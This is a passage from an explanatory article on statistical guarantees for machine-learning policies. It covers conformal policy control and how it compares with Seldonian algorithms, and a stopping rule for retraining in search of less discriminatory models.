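If α is 4%, the highest acceptable cap is 2. The user can apply it by drawing actions from the new policy, always accepting A, and accepting B a quarter of the time. This gives equal shares of A and B but takes an average of 2.5 draws per accepted action.

In practice, nobody knows the harm rates, so the method estimates them from the safe policy's records:

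1. Start with the smallest cap.
2. Reweight the records by importance sampling to estimate the expected loss under the controlled policy.
3. Add an imaginary record with the worst possible outcome, as a safety margin.
4. If the estimate is at most α, raise the cap and repeat. Otherwise, use the last cap that passed.

Later rounds can add records made under the controlled policies, but the cap is always relative to the original safe policy, so a series of updates can't move the reference point. TAME's starting version has the same advantage.

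### Expected risk and high probability

Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × instability

B is the largest possible loss. The instability is roughly the average relative change in the chosen cap when one record replaces another. If the instability is 1%, B is 1 and α is 4%, the expected loss may be almost 5%. The exact weights in the theorem take too long to compute, so the method approximates them, and the proof doesn't strictly cover the approximation. The proof also assumes that the situations the policy encounters don't change.

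Prinster and colleagues say that neither this limit on an average nor a Seldonian limit on a probability is always stronger. When losses lie between 0 and 1, the user can convert one into the other, but at a price:

- If the expected loss is at most 0.25%, then by Markov's inequality the probability of getting a policy with a loss above 5% is at most 5%. The limit on the average must be 20 times stricter than the limit on the policy.
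- If a Seldonian algorithm keeps the loss within 5% with probability 95%, the expected loss is at most 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 100%, or 9.75%.

A limit on average loss is easier to maintain over repeated updates. If each of 20 versions has an expected loss of at most 4%, the average expected loss across the series is also at most 4%, and the user doesn't have to divide the limit among the versions. But one version could still be much worse than the others, so a hospital that must avoid even one dangerous version needs to limit the probability of getting one. An advertiser that cares about total losses may prefer the limit on the average.

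Prinster and colleagues tested the method on tasks where a violation mainly wasted a trial. In one, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for problems that imitate protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon unusable. The method kept this share near the chosen limit. With limits above 60%, which few users would accept for a real harm, it also found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled model, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

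In a second task, the method selected which records to learn from in three data sets. It kept the violation rate at the 20% limit and sometimes produced more accurate predictions than unrestricted selection.

They also tested a related method that removes doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. It kept the share of false claims within the limit and retained at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, often many more. Learn then Test removes more claims partly because it gives a stronger guarantee, one that holds with high probability.

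### Certifying and regulating other people's models

Prinster and colleagues say the greatest difference between their method and Seldonian algorithms is that Seldonian algorithms can certify the solutions they return but cannot regulate a model trained by a third party. But Learn then Test is already an exception, and even an ordinary safety test works on any fixed model, whoever trained it, as long as the test data was not used in training. For example, a hospital could buy a classifier and test it on its own patients' records.

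However, the test can only accept or reject that classifier. If 6% of outcomes are bad and the limit is 5%, the hospital gets NSF. Conformal policy control could instead make a new policy usable by choosing its riskier actions less often.

The definition of a Seldonian algorithm allows such adjustments, and the 2015 policy improvement method already mixed new policies with old ones. A designer could also choose the cap β on candidate data and then run a safety test on the capped policy with held-out data. That would regulate a third party's model with a high-probability guarantee, but it would require more data and might return NSF. Either way, the user must be able to calculate the probability of each action under the new policy, and the seller of a model may not reveal these probabilities.

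### When to stop retraining

Developers also retrain models in search of a fairer one. US discrimination law can hold a firm liable for refusing a less discriminatory policy that meets its business needs equally well. Retraining with a different random seed often produces a model that is just as accurate but differs in how it treats groups, so a firm could in principle search forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when the firm may stop.

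They measure discrimination by the gap between groups' selection rates, such as the shares of applicants who get a loan. The expected benefit of training one more model is

chance of beating the best gap so far × average improvement if it does

After t models, the chance is at most

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for every t at once, so the firm can check its results after each model and decide whether to continue. The improvement can't be larger than the current gap. If the best of 100 models has a gap of 10 points and δ is 0.05, the chance of improvement is at most 7.4%, and the expected benefit of another model is at most 0.74 points. After 1,000 models it would be at most 0.1 points. The firm stops when training another model costs more than the expected reduction in the gap is worth.

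Hays and colleagues tested the rule on data about income, employment and mortgages, using three types of model. The gap often varied by about 20 points between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, the true expected benefit of training one more had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point. The rule generally stopped tens of models later than a firm with perfect information would have. Training the extra models costs little when they are small, and the researchers estimate that all 4 million of theirs could be trained for about $165. The cost could matter for large models.

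The rule assumes that the training procedure stays the same and that each model is an independent draw from it. If the firm changes the procedure because of what it has learned, the bound no longer applies. The rule also has to allow for luck, because the lowest measured gap is usually smaller than the model's true gap. Hays and colleagues assume that this difference doesn't shrink as the search continues. (Their printed inequality has this the wrong way round.)

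The firm can show the result to a court as evidence that it has searched enough, but the rule doesn't show that the chosen model is fair. The model's measured gap is the lowest of many, so it is probably too low. If the firm treats the whole search as candidate selection and keeps some data out of it, it can check the chosen model with a single safety test on that data at the full δ, however many models it has trained.
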